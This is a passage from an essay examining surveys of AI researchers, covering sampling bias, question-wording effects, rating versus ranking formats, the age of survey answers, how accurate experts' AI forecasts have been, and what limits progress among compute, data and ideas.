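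An earlier survey, *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022), found a different pattern. The researchers wrote to 2,652 authors in 2019 and got 524 responses. Industry jobs were about as common among respondents (35%) as among a sample of non-respondents (36%), but academic jobs were more common among respondents (80% compared with 68%; some people had both). Respondents were also less cited, and a third were doctoral students, compared with a fifth of non-respondents.

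Both surveys therefore seem to underrepresent senior researchers. Grace and colleagues found that citation counts had no significant effect on when people expected human-level AI, which suggests that this did not distort that forecast much. It may still distort answers about bottlenecks, because a professor who runs a laboratory may be short of students, while the students may be short of chips.

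### Company researchers who don't publish

AI Impacts' test compares only people on its list, so it can't detect the effect of leaving others off. The list for ESPAI, like those for most of the other surveys, came from recent papers. An engineer whose employer stopped publishing in 2021 wouldn't appear on ESPAI's 2023 list, however important their work was.

O'Donovan and colleagues tried to reach more company researchers by taking names from a preprint site popular with them, where researchers post papers without waiting for a journal. Even so, 77% of respondents worked in universities or research organisations, and the other 23% included government staff. O'Donovan and colleagues warn that company secrecy could make AI researchers harder to reach in future. Building a list from job titles on LinkedIn, as CSET did for its second list, is a better approach because it doesn't depend on papers,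 but CSET used that list only for start-ups.

Leaving out a few thousand company staff would hardly change a survey's findings about what limits a typical researcher's projects. It matters much more when the survey asks what limits the most capable models, because those staff are most of the people worth asking, and a larger sample of professors wouldn't make up for their absence. Surveys also give every respondent the same weight, so a student with four GPUs counts as much as a manager who decides how to use 100,000.

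### Small changes in wording

Grace and colleagues asked about human-level AI in two ways, and the answers differed by a factor of two. Some respondents estimated the chance that machines would outperform people at every task within 10, 20 and 40 years. On average, their answers implied a 50% chance within 34 years. Others estimated how many years it would take to reach a 10%, 50% and 90% chance, and their answers implied a 50% chance within 17 years. AI Impacts weighted the two versions equally to get its headline date of 2047, 24 years after the survey.

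Nobody knows whether asking for years or for probabilities gives more accurate forecasts, or why the answers differ. Questions that ask for probabilities name a number of years, and someone who reads "40 years" may take it as a sensible timescale. The difference found in 2023 also appeared in the 2016, 2019 and 2022 surveys. Zhang and colleagues report that asking for years instead of probabilities made forecasts 57% shorter in 2019. They seem to have read a coefficient of −0.57 on a logarithmic scale as a percentage. The correct figure is about 43%, close to the halving in 2023.

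Grace and colleagues found an even larger difference between answers about tasks and answers about occupations. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every occupation by 2116. Since an occupation is roughly a collection of tasks, the two dates should be close. The occupation question came after questions about particular jobs, such as surgeon, and thinking about those jobs may have made full automation seem further off.

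Other critics object to the survey's slant. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich complains that many questions come from an "existential-risk perspective" and that some require respondents to assume someone will build human-level AI. O'Donovan and colleagues make a similar criticism. The criticism is fair for some of the findings on risk, but it hardly affects the question about the causes of past progress, which required no such assumption.

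A different problem with that question is that suspiciously many answers were 0% or 100%. Some respondents may have given the progress that would remain instead of the progress lost. If the true averages were a 60% loss for one input and a 25% loss for another, and a fifth of respondents made this mistake for both inputs, the measured averages would be 56% and 35%, and the gap would shrink from 35 points to 21. A fifth is plausible, since about that many NLP researchers seem to have read a ranking upside down. AI Impacts tests its questions by having people think aloud as they answer, but this evidently doesn't catch every misreading.

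### Rating, ranking and forced choice

The format of a question can decide which input comes first, even if nobody misreads anything. In this invented example, 100 researchers have settled opinions about compute, data and ideas:

| Researchers | Order of importance | Inputs they consider "very important" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40 | Compute, ideas, data | All three |
| 35 | Data, ideas, compute | Data only |
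| 25 | Ideas, data, compute | Ideas and data |

Three surveys of these same people would produce three different winners:

| Format | Compute | Data | Ideas | Winner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rating: share who say "very important" | 40% | 100% | 65% | Data |
| Ranking: average position (lower is better) | 2.2 | 2.05 | 1.75 | Ideas |
| Forced choice: share who choose it | 40% | 35% | 25% | Compute |

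A rating shows how many people think an input matters, but respondents don't have to choose between inputs. Data gets the highest rating because everyone considers it very important, although only 35 people put it first. Ratings therefore favour inputs that nearly every project needs, whether or not they are scarce.

In a ranking, respondents have to compare the inputs, and second-place votes count towards the result. Ideas come out on top because nobody ranks them last. But a ranking hides the size of the differences. A researcher who badly needs chips and slightly prefers data to ideas gives the same answer as one who puts them in the same order but barely cares about any of them.

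A **forced choice** counts only first choices, so compute wins even though 60 of the 100 researchers put it last. The result also depends on how the survey divides the options. If the survey split compute into "more chips" and "faster chips", and compute's 40 supporters divided evenly between them, data would win with 35%.

CSET's finding that people matter more than compute holds up well across question formats, because respondents put people first both when they rated each factor and when they chose how to spend a doubled budget. They also expected algorithms to overtake compute in the next decade, but that finding comes only from ratings, and a forced choice might have given a different order.

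None of these formats measures a bottleneck directly, because an input can be essential without being scarce. A better question would ask how much more the respondent could achieve with extra amounts of one input, like the one Cunningham and colleagues suggest for research managers. Researchers might find this hard to answer, as many apparently did with ESPAI's halving question, but they would be estimating the right quantity.

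### Answers from 2022 and 2023

CSET asked about constraints on research in the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT, and the latest published ESPAI answers are from October 2023. Surveys can be older than their publication dates suggest. O'Donovan and colleagues published their paper in March 2026 but collected the answers in June and July 2024, before reasoning models arrived, as Tech Brew notes in *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society*.

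Opinion can stay nearly the same for years and then change suddenly. Between the 2016 and 2022 rounds of ESPAI, the forecast date for human-level AI moved only one year earlier, from 2061 to 2060. In the next 14 months it moved 13 years earlier. Other answers barely changed across all three rounds, such as the median respondent's 20% chance of explosive technological progress within two years of human-level AI.

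Answers about researchers' own constraints probably go out of date quickly, because they describe particular projects and machines. Someone who was a doctoral student with four GPUs in 2022 may now work at a company with thousands. The surveys of constraints can't show such changes, because none of them returned to the same people. Zhang and colleagues did this for forecasts, but could match only 49 people between their survey and the 2016 one. The forecast for human-level AI among those 49 moved from 2062 to 2076, while the forecast from the two full samples moved only two years. The 14-year shift wasn't statistically significant, so the matched group was too small to show whether individuals had changed their minds.

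The newest large surveys mostly ask about AI's effects on society. The UCL survey covered risks, benefits, responsibility, research funding and whether artificial general intelligence is inevitable (51% agreed and 24% disagreed). On training data, it asked only whether companies should need permission to use it. Its published results include no question about whether compute, data or ideas limit research.

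The closest question was an open one about the one thing that worried respondents most about AI. Only 0.6% of the 3,718 answers concerned costs, including one complaint that "only the rich and big organizations can afford the GPUs". Another 1.0% were about progress slowing down. Someone who had waited three days for a cluster might still have named misinformation or job losses as their greatest worry, so the low figure for costs doesn't mean that few researchers lacked compute in 2024.

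O'Donovan and colleagues describe two other recent surveys with a similar focus. The Pew Research Center compared the views of 1,013 AI experts with those of the public, and Bao and colleagues asked 2,352 AI scientists about risks and benefits. AI Impacts ran another round of ESPAI in 2024, but its *FAQ* still lists the results as "coming soon". If that round repeated the question about inputs, its answers would be the most useful update available, though already about two years old.

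### How good the forecasts were

Grace and colleagues asked in 2023 when AI could solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, without further human input. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance within 27 years. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, the Navier–Stokes problem, according to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026). About 10,000 AI agents took 88 hours to show that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. The article also reports a dispute over credit, in which OpenAI denies using a method from a mathematician's unpublished work. Whoever deserves the credit, the solution came about 24 years before the survey's 50% date.

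One early success doesn't prove a forecast wrong, since a 50% chance within 27 years implies about a 7% chance within three, if the chance is the same every year. The example stands out partly because people remember the biggest misses. A fair test would score all 39 tasks in the survey, including folding laundry and wiring a house.

Wider evidence also suggests that forecasters have recently been too cautious. In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Todd found that superforecasters and the public were furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected too little progress, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had been more optimistic than most but still predicted that models would score only 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026. They reached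 94% by September.

Researchers have not always been too cautious, though. Zhang and colleagues checked how many of the milestones in the 2016 survey AI had reached by January 2022. The forecasts implied about four, but AI had reached two, a difference that could be due to chance. AI beat top poker players about two years before the date by which respondents had given it a 50% chance of doing so, and it mastered a set of Atari games more than 13 years before the equivalent date. Respondents in 2019, five or six months before the Atari result became public, still put the 50% date for that milestone at 2024.

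Researchers' forecasts are therefore poor guides to when something will happen. The recent errors are a good reason to expect many things sooner than the 2023 survey suggested, but they don't justify correcting every forecast by the same factor. Although one Millennium Prize problem was solved in about a ninth of the forecast time, progress in mathematics may have sped up much more than progress in housework, and the next milestone could arrive later than forecast.

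### Why fast progress doesn't identify the bottleneck

If AI progress was faster than researchers expected, that doesn't show they were wrong about what limits it, because we can't tell from the speed alone which input improved more than expected. Suppose forecasters expected compute to grow fivefold in a year and methods to become three times as efficient, for a combined gain of 15-fold. If the actual gain was 45-fold, compute might have grown 15-fold, or methods might have become nine times as efficient.

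People who think compute, data or ideas limit progress can each cite the Navier–Stokes result as evidence. Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours adds up to about 100 years of continuous work by one agent, which suggests that compute mattered a great deal. But 10,000 copies of a 2023 model would probably have failed, so better methods mattered too. Automatic proof-checking also gives mathematics an unusually good supply of training data. To separate these explanations, OpenAI could give the same problem to the same agents with a tenth of the compute, and to an older model with ten times the original amount.

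The forecasting record also casts more doubt on some survey answers than on others. Researchers who reported abandoning a project for lack of data were recalling their own experience, so a bad forecast about mathematics is little reason to doubt them. Researchers' views on what caused a decade of progress are less certain, because they had to imagine how the decade could have gone differently. Their expectation that algorithms would matter more by 2032 deserves the most caution, because it is a forecast.

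The existing data could at least show whether people who credited compute made better forecasts than people who credited ideas. Grace and colleagues published anonymised responses, and Tom Adamczewski's *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* comes with open-source code for analysing them. Few respondents may have answered questions about both the causes of progress and the dates of milestones, because AI Impacts assigned most questions at random. If those who credited compute consistently expected the milestones sooner, and the milestones then arrived early, that would be some evidence that they understood the causes of progress better.
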